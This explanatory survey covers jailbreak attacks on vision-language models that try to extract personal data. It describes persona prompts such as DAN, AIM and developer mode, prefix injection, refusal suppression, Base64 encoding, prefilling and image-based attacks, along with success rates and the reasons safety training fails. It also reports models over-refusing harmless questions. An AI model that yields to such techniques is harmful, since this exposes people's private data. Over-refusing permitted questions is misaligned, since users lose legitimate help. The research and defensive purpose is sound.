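# Jailbreak attacks on vision-language models and the disclosure of personal data

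## What the attacks are and what they aim at

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. A user can give it a photograph of a person and ask who the person is and where they live, and developers train many VLMs to refuse such questions. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. The best-known jailbreaks were written for text-only chatbots, and researchers have since tried them on VLMs to see whether they elicit personal data (often called PII, for personally identifiable information).

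### From an image to an answer

Most VLMs are language models with extra parts that let them process pictures. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual design. An image encoder turns the pixels into vectors, lists of numbers that represent what the picture contains. A connector then converts those vectors into the form in which the language model takes in words. Language models represent each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector, so the picture becomes a series of extra tokens next to the question. In some systems, the connector is instead a separate model that describes the picture in ordinary words.

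The language model then produces the answer one token at a time. Jin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakZoo*, write the probability of a whole answer as a product, given here in slightly simpler notation:

$$p(y \mid v, x) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} p(y_i \mid v, x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Here $v$ is the image, $x$ is the question and $y_1, \dots, y_m$ are the tokens of the answer. Each token depends on the image, the question and every token the model has already produced. Several attacks rely on the dependence on earlier tokens, because an answer tends to continue the way it began. The formula also has no term for the source of a fact, so a name on a badge in the photograph, a name from the training data and a name that merely sounds plausible all come out as likely next tokens.

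The language model gets its abilities from pretraining on very large collections of text. Safety training then teaches it to refuse or redirect certain requests. Jin and colleagues describe two methods of safety training. In the first, developers write prompts with the answers they want and adjust the model until its own answers come close to them. The second is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people score the model's answers, a separate reward model learns to predict the scores, and developers adjust the language model towards answers with higher predicted scores, usually over several rounds. Both methods make refusal more probable on inputs that resemble the training examples, rather than installing a rule such as "never give an address".

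Developers often build a VLM by tuning a safety-trained language model on image tasks. Ye, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models*, report that this tuning can weaken the earlier safety training, and weakens it more when more of the model's parameters change. The image encoder often stays fixed during tuning and gets no safety training. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, find that safety training is commonly strongest for text.

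### What counts as a jailbreak

The most useful definition of a jailbreak attack comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), a paper on text-only models. It starts with a base request, a prompt P that asks for something the model's safety training teaches it to avoid. The attack turns P into a modified prompt P′ and submits it to try to get an on-topic answer to P. The paper assumes an attacker who uses an ordinary chat window and cannot see the model's parameters or change the operator's standing instructions.

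Under this definition, a model that answers a plain question has not been jailbroken, even if the answer is harmful. This matters for VLMs because many of them disclose personal data without an attack. *PII-VisBench* (Shahariar, Al Nazi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open-source VLMs on 20 kinds of personal question about 200 faces, with no attack added. InternVL3 14B refused about 95% of the questions, while LLaVA 1.5 7B, an older model, refused about a third. When the researchers asked the larger LLaVA 1.5 for the address of a person in an AI-generated portrait, it gave a specific street address.

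Refusal rates also vary with the kind of data requested, averaging 90% for social security numbers and 14% for gender across the 18 models. Describing a picture often involves saying whether it shows a man or a woman, and some developers may never have meant their models to refuse that. A prompt that gets such a model to state someone's gender hasn't bypassed any safeguard. A test therefore has to make the request without the attack first, and attribute to the attack only the additional disclosures.

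*Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates jailbreaks from hallucinations by intent and trigger, but elsewhere it applies "jailbreak" to incorrect or inappropriate output in general. The invented street address would then count as a jailbreak although nobody attacked the model. The narrower sense is more useful for fixing the problem because it distinguishes two cases. A model that answers the plain question needs safety training that it never had or has lost, whereas a model that answers only under attack has the training but needs it to work on more unusual inputs.

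### Four ways personal data gets into an answer

According to *Defeating Cerberus* (2025), the European Union's data protection regulation defines personal data as all information related to an identified or identifiable person. That includes eye colour as well as passport numbers. It also includes data that get into a model's answer in quite different ways, and the harm depends heavily on how they got there.

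Sometimes the model reads personal data from the image. For example, a VLM returns the name on a conference badge when given a photograph of the badge and asked what is printed on it. *VisualLeakBench* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests this route with 1,000 synthetic images and 50 real screenshots. The harm may be slight when the text goes only to the person who supplied the image, who already had the data. It grows when the model runs inside software that handles other people's screenshots and passes the text on. Models also make reading errors, and *MultiPriv* (2025) records both personal data that they missed and personal data they reported that was not in the image.

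A model can also disclose personal data recalled from its training data. Given a photo of a famous footballer in a plain shirt, it may give the player's name and birthplace, neither of which appears in the picture. This does little harm to a celebrity, but the same ability would let someone identify a stranger from a snapshot taken on a bus, and the stranger would have no way to find out.

A model can also infer personal details from what a picture shows. It can name the city in a holiday photograph from a well-known tower in the background, and *Assessing Privacy Preservation and Utility in Online Vision-Language Models* (2026) used photographs of 11 landmarks to study this kind of inference. A model can similarly estimate someone's age from their face, or guess their religion or state of health. The harm is more serious with religion and health, because a correct guess exposes something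 the person may have kept private and a wrong one labels them falsely. Deleting records from the training data would not prevent these inferences, because the model can make them without any record of the person.

Finally, the model may make the data up. Asked for the birthday of a computer-generated face, it can produce a date even though the person doesn't exist and no data has leaked. If the face is real and the user believes the answer, the person pictured may be harmed, and an invented address may also harm whoever lives there. Shahariar and colleagues argue that giving a made-up but specific address for a real person is still a safety failure, because the harm lies in the act of disclosure and not only in its accuracy. That seems right as a judgement of the model's behaviour, but such answers don't show how much private information leaked.

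Shahariar and colleagues checked by hand the answers to 400 questions about names and dates of birth and found only nine correct. The questions were split evenly across four levels of visibility, meaning how much information about the pictured person can be found online. Seven of the correct answers were about the most visible people and two were about people of medium visibility. None were about real people with almost no online presence or synthetic faces. The sample is small and covers only two kinds of data.

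### The attack families

An attack family is a group of jailbreaks that use the same technique. The attacks that researchers have most often carried over to questions about personal data fall into six families. The right-hand column of the table shows each technique applied to a request that no model would refuse.

| Family | Device | The device on a harmless request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persona | Gives the model a character to play whose answers would differ from its own | A ship's captain explains the tides |
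| Prefix injection | Fixes the opening words of the answer, so that a refusal would read oddly after them | A soup recipe has to open with a cheerful greeting |
| Refusal suppression | Forbids the phrases and caveats that refusals usually contain | A book review may not apologise or add a disclaimer |
| Style constraint | Demands a form of writing in which the usual refusal does not fit | An account of rainbows uses only short words |
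| Few-shot | Puts worked examples before the request, so that answering continues a pattern | Three countries with their capitals come before a fourth country |
| Payload splitting | Cuts the request into pieces that the model has to join before it can answer | "Umbrella" arrives in two halves, followed by a question about it |

Wei and colleagues trace these devices to two weaknesses of safety training, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. The seven attacks in *PII-VisBench* all fall within the six families. Two are personas, and the few-shot attack presents its examples as structured data, which also constrains the format. Real prompts often combine devices in this way. Wei and colleagues point out that the widely shared "DAN" prompt for ChatGPT used both a character and a required opening.

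Prefix injection is easily confused with prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that a model processes, such as a web page or an image, to override what the user or operator asked for. Jain and colleagues class prompt injection as an attack on control of the model, and jailbreaks as attacks on its safety training. The two do share techniques. *SoK* (October 2026), a catalogue of prompt-injection attacks, has categories for personas, required openings, refusal suppression and worked examples. *JailBound* (November 2026) lists prefix injection and few-shot demonstration among its attack types. The families from 2023 therefore remain in use as categories, though being listed in a taxonomy is not evidence that an attack still works on current models.

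### Sorting by point of entry

Jain and colleagues observe that earlier surveys of attacks on VLMs tend to sort them by modality, attack surface or application, and sort them instead by the attacker's goal. The main points of entry to a VLM are the text prompt, text drawn inside the image, and altered pixels. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) distinguishes the last two. Attacks such as FigStep render the request as text in an image and need only ordinary use of the model. Pixel attacks compute small changes to an image that shift the model's output, and they generally need more access to the model's internals.

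An attack's device and its point of entry are separate classifications, so every attack that works through readable content has a place in both. A persona can be described in typed text or shown in a picture. Chen and colleagues describe an attack called Visual Role-Play, which puts the character in an image and pairs it with harmless-looking text. The pieces of a split request can be spread over several images, or over an image and a sentence. Altered pixels fit less neatly because they contain no instruction that a person could read. Even so, Ye and colleagues describe pixel attacks that aim to make the model begin its response with agreement, as prefix injection does with a written instruction.

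Researchers have covered this grid unevenly. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (Wang, Long and colleagues, mid-2024) found that attacks on VLMs had borrowed constraints on the answer from text-only work but had hardly used fictional settings. Visual Role-Play, also from 2024, is an early exception. Of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 58 involve image or video input. *PII-VisBench* instead puts the whole attack in the text and uses an ordinary portrait as the image. Its results therefore apply to the typed versions of the six families and provide little evidence about drawn text or altered pixels.

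### Refusal rate and attack success rate

The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that a study counts as successful. Studies use different criteria for success, so their counts can be far apart.

Suppose a tester asks a model for the home address of the person in each of 100 computer-generated portraits. The model declines 80 times, a refusal rate of 80%. The tester repeats the questions with an attack added, and the model declines 50 times. Of the other 50 answers, 20 are off topic, 18 state that the picture shows no address, and 12 give an address.

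The attack success rate is 50% if any answer other than a refusal counts as a success, 12% if the answer must contain an address, and zero if the address must also be correct, because the people do not exist. Wei and colleagues would label the 20 wandering answers "unclear", neither a success nor a refusal, and they do not score accuracy. The model answered 20 of the plain questions without any attack, so the attack reduced refusals by 30 percentage points, not 50.

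A refusal and a disclosure can occur in the same answer. In *VisualLeakBench*, which counts an attack as successful if personal data leaks, Claude 4 often copied out the data and then added a warning. A check that searches for apologetic phrases can count such an answer as a refusal. Shahariar and colleagues therefore report both the refusal rate and a conditional disclosure rate, which is the share of non-refusing answers that contain personal data. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025), a toolbox for testing jailbreaks on VLMs, scores how harmful an answer is, how well it matches the attacker's intent and how much detail it gives.

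Both rates also depend on the judge, meaning the rule, model or person that classifies each answer. For Qwen2.5 7B and the most visible people in *PII-VisBench*, a search for stock phrases gave a refusal rate of 57%, while two models acting as judges gave 28% and 82%.

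## Why safety training leaves openings

In 2023, Wei and colleagues put the success of jailbreaks down to two weaknesses of safety training, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

### Competing objectives

A chatbot's training rewards it for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and refusing certain requests. When either of the first two goals conflicts with refusing, the resulting failure is called competing objectives. Suppose a developer trains a model not to reveal how detective novels end. A user asks for the ending of one and tells the model to begin its answer by expressing delight at the question. Training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions like this one, so the model tends to comply. In ordinary text, a refusal rarely follows such an opening, so the model is then likely to reveal the ending.

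Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training formula. OpenAI based GPT-4 on the method it had used for InstructGPT, an earlier instruction-following model. In simplified notation, that method looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \;+\; \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\log \pi(z)]$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, $\pi_0$ is the model before this stage of training, $z$ is pretraining text, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are weights. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the KL divergence, measures how far two probability distributions differ. The reward can be higher for a refusal, but the other terms keep the model close to its earlier behaviour. Even safety training therefore penalises a refusal that reads very unnaturally.

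The success of these attacks depends on the wording of the added text, not just its presence. GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 22% of 32 harmful requests when it was required to open enthusiastically, compared with 6% when only a greeting was required. It gave on-topic answers to 25% when the usual refusal phrases were forbidden, and to none when the rules were reversed to invite apologies. With 32 requests, these differences amount to five and eight requests.

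### Mismatched generalisation

Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a kind of input that it has never learned to refuse. The resulting failure is called mismatched generalisation. The clearest case in 2023 was Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. A user could encode the question about the detective novel in Base64, and a model that had learned Base64 in pretraining would decode and answer it.

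When Wei and colleagues used Base64 for both request and answer, GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 34% of the harmful requests and Claude v1.3 to 38%. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for 3%, because it mostly couldn't read the requests, not because its safety training was better, and 91% of its outputs were unclear. Other languages, words split into pieces and unusual output formats can work the same way.

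The paper argues that larger models won't solve the problem by themselves, because safety training has to cover each new ability and competing objectives come from the training formula, whatever the model's size. It concludes that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter that can't decode Base64 can't flag a request written in it. The argument seems even stronger for VLMs, which can also read text in pictures and combine several images, while most of their safety training concerns typed text.

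### The 2023 results and later tests

In 2023, Wei and colleagues tried 30 attack methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. These models are now several generations old, so the results don't describe current ones. The team used 32 requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests and labelled the answers by hand, counting any on-topic answer as a success. Without an attack, GPT-4 answered one of the requests and Claude v1.3 answered none. Most individual methods worked on fewer than half of the requests, but the best combinations worked on 94% with GPT-4 and 84% with Claude v1.3. On all three models, every request succeeded with at least one attack.

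To check that they hadn't tuned the attacks to those 32 requests, the researchers had GPT-4 write a further 317, keeping only requests that both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 refused. They didn't look at the new requests until they had collected the models' answers. The best attacks succeeded on 93% of them with GPT-4 and 89% with Claude v1.3.

Training a model against one kind of attack can leave it open to others. The most effective role-play prompt worked on 75% of the 32 requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude v1.3, which had apparently been trained against harmful role play. But Claude v1.3 also refused a harmless question inside the same role play, and other kinds of attack still worked on it.

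Later tests suggest that developers have closed some of these openings, though unevenly. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* includes attacks that disguise a request as mirrored or Base64 text and draw it into an image. These attacks succeeded on 81% and 83% of 313 harmful requests with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, but on at most 2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. An attack counted as successful if the answer scored at least 0.5 from an automatic judge that rates how specific and convincing answers are. The study doesn't establish whether training or a separate filter made the difference.

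Open models still have this weakness. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) encoded 100 harmful requests in four ways and sent them as text to Qwen3-VL 8B. An automatic judge rated between 17% and 63% of the answers harmful, depending on the encoding. The model gave harmful answers to only 2% of a different set of harmful requests written in plain words.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) retests the 2023 account more directly. Shida and colleagues attacked gpt-oss-20b, a text model that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback and had also trained to rank instructions by their source and to reason about safety before answering. The attack combined a layout that contrasts good and bad examples, an expert persona, and a request that the model rate its own answer. The layout alone succeeded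 in one of seven categories of harm, and the full combination succeeded in five. Shida and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to resist each technique separately but not their combination, which is mismatched generalisation. They add that the extra tasks leave less of the model's reasoning for safety.

The result agrees with the 2023 finding that combining devices works better than using one, but it is weak evidence for the explanation. The study used 70 requests, but the comparison's percentages are based on categories, not individual requests, so one category changes the rate by 14 percentage points. The layout and the self-rating reached five categories without the persona, so adding the persona made no measurable difference. The comparison also lacks results for the persona alone and the self-rating alone, which are needed to support the claim about separate resistance. Nobody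 measured whether the extra tasks crowded out reasoning about safety.

### The first few words of an answer

Both of the 2023 explanations start from the prompt. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, looked instead at the model's answer and found that safety training had changed little beyond the first few tokens. They call this shallow alignment.

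The formula for the probability of an answer shows why that is a weakness. With the first token split off from the rest, it reads

$$p(y \mid v, x) = p(y_1 \mid v, x) \times p(y_2, \dots, y_m \mid v, x, y_1)$$

Let $y$ be an answer that gives away the end of the detective novel and begins with "The". Suppose safety training cuts the probability of "The" as the first token to 0.01, but leaves the probability of the rest, once "The" is there, at 0.9. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.009, and the model looks safe. If an attack raises the first factor to 0.95, the probability of the whole answer jumps to 0.855, although the second factor hasn't moved. Had training also cut the second factor to 0.05, the result would be under 0.05 even after the attack. (Real attacks also change the prompt $x$, so in practice both factors move.)

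Qi and colleagues tested this on text-only models with 330 harmful instructions. Llama 2 7B Chat, a safety-trained model from 2023, began 96% of its answers with one of two stock refusal phrases. Its base version, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 69% of the instructions. That rate fell to 2% when the researchers began each answer with a short apology and refusal and let the base model continue. The base model had already learned how to continue a refusal during pretraining, so safety training only had to make it start one.

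They then compared the next-token probabilities of the safety-trained model and the base model at each position in a set of harmful answers. The KL divergence between the two was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. They also tested prefilling, which means writing the start of a harmful answer for the safety-trained model. The rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to 42% after five prefilled tokens and 56% after twenty. Prefilling requires control over the model's output, which users of open models have. Prefix injection is meant to have the same effect by asking the model to write the opening itself.

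The usual training methods give a model little practice in refusing after it has started to comply. Human-written example answers don't switch to a refusal halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening to recover from. Later work adds mathematical reasons. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that early tokens get a stronger training signal because every later prediction depends on them. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives a theorem on when ordinary training leaves late-token predictions close to the base model's.

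If shallowness causes the weakness, deeper training should reduce it. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat further on 256 artificial examples of answers that start harmfully and then switch to a refusal. This cut the share of harmful answers after five prefilled tokens from 42% to 3%. The model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. But an attack that appends a computer-optimised string to the request still worked on 18% of the instructions, about half as often as before. So shallowness explains a good part of the problem but probably not all of it.

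Shallow alignment may also explain why later tuning damages refusals so easily. After six steps of training on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful answers from Llama 2 7B Chat rose from 1.5% to 88%, and the largest changes were again in the first few tokens. Even tuning on harmless summaries of conversations raised the share to 23%. Shallow alignment is therefore a plausible reason why turning a language model into a VLM weakens its refusals, though these experiments involved no images.

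Researchers still treat shallowness as the normal outcome of safety training and look for ways to avoid it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) orders the training in stages. This suppressed unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 of an answer about 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model write an assessment before it replies, and the effect of training spreads over the whole assessment. Qi and colleagues' measure of depth requires the token probabilities of both a trained model and its base version. Developers of closed models don't publish those, so the depth of training in the leading commercial models is unknown.

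### Recognising a harmful request without refusing it

A model can fail to refuse because it doesn't register that a request is harmful, or because it registers the harm and answers anyway. Earlier work on VLMs favoured the first explanation: adding an image was supposed to blur the model's distinction between harmful and harmless requests. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, argue for the second. (This is a different group from the one behind the 2023 paper.)

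Wei, Li and colleagues object to the test data in earlier work, which moved the harmful part of the text into a picture, so that the text asked only how to perform "this activity". A change in behaviour could then come from the new wording as easily as from the image. Abstract harms such as privacy violations are also hard to show in a picture. In their own tests, they therefore left the harmful text explicit and added an image to it.

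The researchers took the vector $h$ that represents the last input token at each layer and sorted the inputs into harmless ones, harmful ones that the model refused, and harmful ones that it answered. A simple linear classifier could use these vectors to tell the three groups apart almost perfectly in the middle and deep layers. This suggests that the model did not mistake the answered requests for harmless ones, since their vectors would then have resembled those of harmless inputs. Many of the harmful answers also contained warnings about risk or illegality.

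The next step was to measure how far an image moves an input from refusal towards compliance. For each layer, they defined a jailbreak direction $d$ and a score $s$:

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{jail}} - \mu_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{jail}} - \mu_{\text{ref}} \rVert}, \qquad s = \big(h(v,x) - h(\varnothing,x)\big) \cdot d$$

The vectors $\mu_{\text{jail}}$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ are the averages for harmful inputs that the model answered and refused, respectively. The vector $d$ has length one and points from refusal to jailbreak. The bracket is the total change that the image $v$ makes to the representation of the text $x$, and $s$ is the part of that change along $d$.

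The defence, JRS-Rem, replaces $h$ with $h - s\,d$ as the model begins its answer if $s$ is more than a fifth of the length of the total change. This removes the movement towards the jailbreak state and leaves the rest of the image's contribution. The researchers computed $d$ from only 50 answered and 50 refused inputs. They tested the method on three VLMs and counted an attack as successful if at least two of three automatic judges classified the answer as harmful.

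With LLaVA 1.5 7B, a model from 2023, attack success on HADES (the dataset that supplied the direction) fell from 85% to 12% for images that combined a related picture with drawn keywords. On another dataset, RedTeam2K, it fell from 50% to 22%. When only the image contained the harmful content, attack success on HADES fell less, from 67% to 35%. The model's scores on three tests of ordinary ability barely changed. In the opposite experiment, pushing the vectors of refused requests along $d$ turned 68% to 80% of them into jailbreaks.

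The researchers chose $d$ to separate answered inputs from refused ones, so it is hardly surprising that answered inputs lie further along it. The better evidence is that a direction from one dataset works on others, and that moving vectors either way along it changes the model's behaviour. It is less certain that the model "recognises" the harm, because a classifier can find information in a vector that the model never uses, and a warning may just reflect the model's usual style. However, *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) offers related evidence from text-only models. It finds that inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful answer reveals a clear internal signal of harm, which gets clearer as the answer gets longer.

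The hypothesis also fits the first-tokens account, since JRS-Rem intervenes only at the first step of the answer and still changes most of the rest.

Wei, Li and colleagues note that the method does not defend against text-only jailbreaks, that it needs access to the model's internals, and that they tested no model above 19 billion parameters. They also warn that an attacker could misuse the direction. Another limit, which matters for questions about people in photographs, is that the score $s$ compares the same text with and without the image, so the effect of a persona or a required opening in the typed text largely cancels out. An attack written entirely in the text and paired with an ordinary portrait might therefore succeed without a large shift for the defence to remove.

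### Does an image make a jailbreak easier?

Adding a blank image to harmful requests raised attack success on LLaVA 1.5 7B by 28 percentage points, according to Wei, Li and colleagues. But Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, found that images don't make every VLM easier to jailbreak. In their study, 26 experienced testers wrote 363 pairs of attacks, each with an image version and a text-only version that used the same strategy. The study tested the attacks on four models, and 17 annotators rated how harmful the answers were without knowing which model or version had produced them.

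*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) repeated the test on those models' successors. The table shows the share of attacks that produced a harmful answer.

| Model | Tested in | With image | Text only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | first study | 9% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | first study | 5% | 12% |
| Pixtral 12B | first study | 61% | 63% |
| Qwen VL Plus | first study | 47% | 31% |
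| GPT-5 | follow-up | 27% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | follow-up | 19% | 20% |
| Pixtral Large | follow-up | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen Omni | follow-up | 35% | 33% |

In the first study, text-only attacks did better on three of the four models, by about four points on average across all four. In the follow-up, the difference nearly vanished for every model except Pixtral Large. The follow-up's running text gives different figures for some of the older models, but the figures in its table match the first study's totals. The rise for GPT and Claude between the two rounds coincided with fewer outright refusals, but different annotators rated each round, so the comparison between rounds is less reliable than the one between columns.

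Of the 726 prompts, 440 used personas, suggested openings or refusal suppression, so many text-only versions already contained a jailbreak and an image had less to add. In 211 of the 363 image versions, the picture was harmless and the harmful content was in the text. The wording also differed within a pair, because the text-only version had to say what the picture showed. For example, "When did this open?" beside a photograph of the Eiffel Tower would become "When did the Eiffel Tower open?" A model that misread the picture could look safer than it was.

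*Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, from October 2026, first tested 313 plain requests without an image on five models, where they succeeded between 0.3% and 9% of the time. Adding an unrelated, harmless photograph made little difference. Success fell from 1.3% to zero on GPT-4o, and the largest increase was from 8.6% to 10.9%, on GLM-4.1V-Thinking. The CS-DJ attack, which breaks the request into parts and draws them in a grid of other pictures, raised success to 28% on GPT-4o, 32% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 84% on GLM-4.1V-Thinking.

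That increase reflects more than the image, because CS-DJ also replaces the plain typed request with a harmless-looking one that refers to the picture. The study's narrower experiments hold the instruction fixed and vary only the surrounding pictures. In the best-controlled of these, the researchers swapped pictures generated to match each request between requests. On Qwen3-VL 8B, success fell by 12 points when the pictures no longer matched. No other model showed a significant effect. Raising the number of distinct pictures in the grid from one to nine had no detectable effect on the two models tested, although the attack's inventors had attributed its success to visual complexity. An unintended difference in padding and borders coincided with a 19-point gap on Gemma 3 4B.

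The researchers attribute only the 12-point effect to a single image property, and even there they can't separate the effect of a related picture from that of one that fits the text well. Their automatic judge's scores also differed from a second judge's by up to 18 points, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of an image's mere presence by attaching the same blank white canvas to every request and leaving the text unchanged. On Pixtral 12B, the share of 100 harmful requests that received harmful answers rose from 48% to 81%. The rate also rose on LLaVA 1.5 7B, by 39 percentage points. But the canvas cut the rate from 18% to zero on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and barely changed it on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

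The caution also extends to harmless questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 12% of harmless questions that sound harmful when they came as text, and 63% when they came with the canvas. The caution doesn't seem to follow a sensible policy about risk, because irrelevant details of the image also affect refusals. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusal rate was 22 percentage points higher with a black canvas than with a white one.

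So there is no general answer to whether an image helps an attacker. Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from the models they used and the text they sent with the image. The representation-shift study used older open models, on which even a blank image weakens refusals, while several newer models become stricter when they receive one. Pixtral 12B appears in both the red-teaming study and the blank-canvas study, so the choice of model can't explain why an image made almost no difference in the first and a 33-point difference in the second. The most likely explanation is that the testers' written attacks already got past most of the refusals that a blank canvas overcomes when the request is plain, though the studies also used different requests and judges.

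The text seems to matter more than the image for refusals too. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten VLMs on the same harmful requests with no image, a blank image, a harmless image, a harmful image and text drawn in an image. Five of the models refused more than 90% of the time in every condition. When a harmful image came with an unrelated harmless question, nine of the ten refused less than 26% of the time. When the image contained harmful text and the typed question was neutral, refusal rates ranged from 62% to 100%, which suggests the models read the drawn words and treated them much like typed ones.

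Li and colleagues also looked for the neurons that drive refusals in each model. For harmful text, they found an average of 88, under 0.01% of the total. Resetting these to their average activity on harmless inputs reduced refusals by 9 to 33 points. For harmful images, they found between zero and nine neurons per model, and resetting those had no consistent effect. This is compatible with the representation-shift account, since an image can disrupt a refusal that depends on the text even if the model hardly checks the image itself for harm.

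Safety training that relies on the text of a request doesn't work well for questions about a person in a photograph. "Who is this?" has the same words whether the picture shows a cartoon character or a stranger, so the text gives the model little reason to refuse one and answer the other. Such questions also have no meaningful text-only version to serve as a baseline. To measure an attack's effect, researchers need to test the plain question and the attack with the same portrait, in the same file format and at the same size. Otherwise the image itself could affect the result, since even changing the colour of a blank canvas can shift the refusal rate by more than 20 points.

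## Persona attacks

In a persona attack, the user asks the model to play a character who has no rules. For example, a model may be trained not to reveal how detective novels end. A user asks it to play a gossiping theatre usher who has never kept a secret, and then asks who the murderer is. To refuse, the model would have to break character as well as leave the question unanswered.

### Three kinds of character

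The best-known personas of 2023 differ in how they introduce the character. AIM sets up a story in which an amoral adviser answers another character's questions, so a harmful answer is nominally fiction. Evil Confidant has the model play a malicious companion who talks directly to the user, without a surrounding story. In DAN, short for "do anything now", the user tells the chatbot that it has a second self to which the developer's rules don't apply. In a related version, the user claims to have switched on a "developer mode".

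Wei and colleagues tested AIM, Evil Confidant and two developer-mode prompts, but not DAN. The table shows how many of their 32 harmful requests received an on-topic answer. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions an operator gives a model before the conversation starts.

| Persona | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude v1.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIM | 75% | 97% | 0% |
| Evil Confidant, typed by the user | 0% | 66% | 0% |
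| Evil Confidant, as the system prompt | 53% | 88% | not tested |
| Developer mode | 53% | 78% | 0% |
| Developer mode with a rant | 50% | 97% | 9% |

Wei and colleagues describe AIM as a combination of techniques, and say that all four prompts rely on detailed instructions and required openings as well as a persona. The persona alone might be less effective.

Claude v1.3 refused even a harmless control question under the AIM and Evil Confidant prompts. Under the plain developer-mode prompt, it answered the harmless question and refused all the harmful ones.

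### Personas in circulation

Most of these prompts came from ordinary users. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. They identified 1,405 as jailbreaks. Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 79% posted only once, but 28 kept working on their prompts for more than 100 days.

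Grouping the jailbreaks by similarity of wording produced 131 clusters, of which only 11 contained nine or more prompts. The most widespread cluster consisted of DAN and its close variants, which first appeared in January 2023 and stopped spreading after October, possibly because developers had patched their models against them. Prompts in other clusters told the model to play two characters who always disagree, or placed all the instructions inside an imaginary computer.

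Shen and colleagues then took five prompts from each of the 11 large clusters and combined them with 390 questions that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. They counted an attempt as successful if the model answered the question. On GPT-3.5, the average success rate was 69%, and the best prompt reached 99.8%. Five prompts exceeded 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

These figures overstate the effect of the prompts, because the questions included requests for legal and financial advice and help with political lobbying, and the models answered many of these without any attack. In some of these categories, adding a jailbreak lowered the success rate. The researchers mainly attributed this to badly designed prompts that led the model to refuse.

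By November 2023, OpenAI had released a version of ChatGPT on which 71% of the prompts worked less than a tenth of the time. But when the researchers changed 10% of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate of those prompts rose from 48% to 86%. The new safeguard seems to have detected particular wordings more than the technique behind them.

Blocking role play more broadly would also block many legitimate users. When Shen and colleagues mapped the prompts by meaning, most jailbreaks were close to ordinary requests to play a character in a game or story.

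AIM still works on some recent open models. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a defence, also reports how often undefended models repelled AIM. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3.5 9B repelled every attack, Llama 3.1 8B repelled 57%, and Gemma 3 4B repelled none. The difference between Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B probably comes from their training, since they are similar in size.

Within the Qwen3 family, the share of persona attacks repelled fell from 45% at 0.6 billion parameters to 12% at 4 billion, then rose to 99% at 32 billion. The smallest model may have repelled more attacks than the 4-billion-parameter model because it is too weak to adopt the persona properly, but the study didn't test this.

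### Why a character gets past a refusal

There are at least three candidate explanations. One is competing objectives: the model has learned to follow instructions, and the role is a list of them. DAN fits this explanation well because it gives many directions for playing the part and includes a required opening.

Another possible explanation is that refusals are rare in fiction. Stories in the pretraining text contain many villains who explain their plans and very few who refuse to. A third explanation is that the model keeps some internal representation of who is speaking. If safety training attached refusals mainly to the helpful assistant, having the model speak as someone else would weaken them.

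These explanations overlap, but they lead to different predictions. If persona attacks work because of their instructions, the authority of those instructions should matter. If they work because of the fiction, a harmless character or story should help too. If they work because of the speaker the model represents, the character's traits should matter even when the instructions stay the same.

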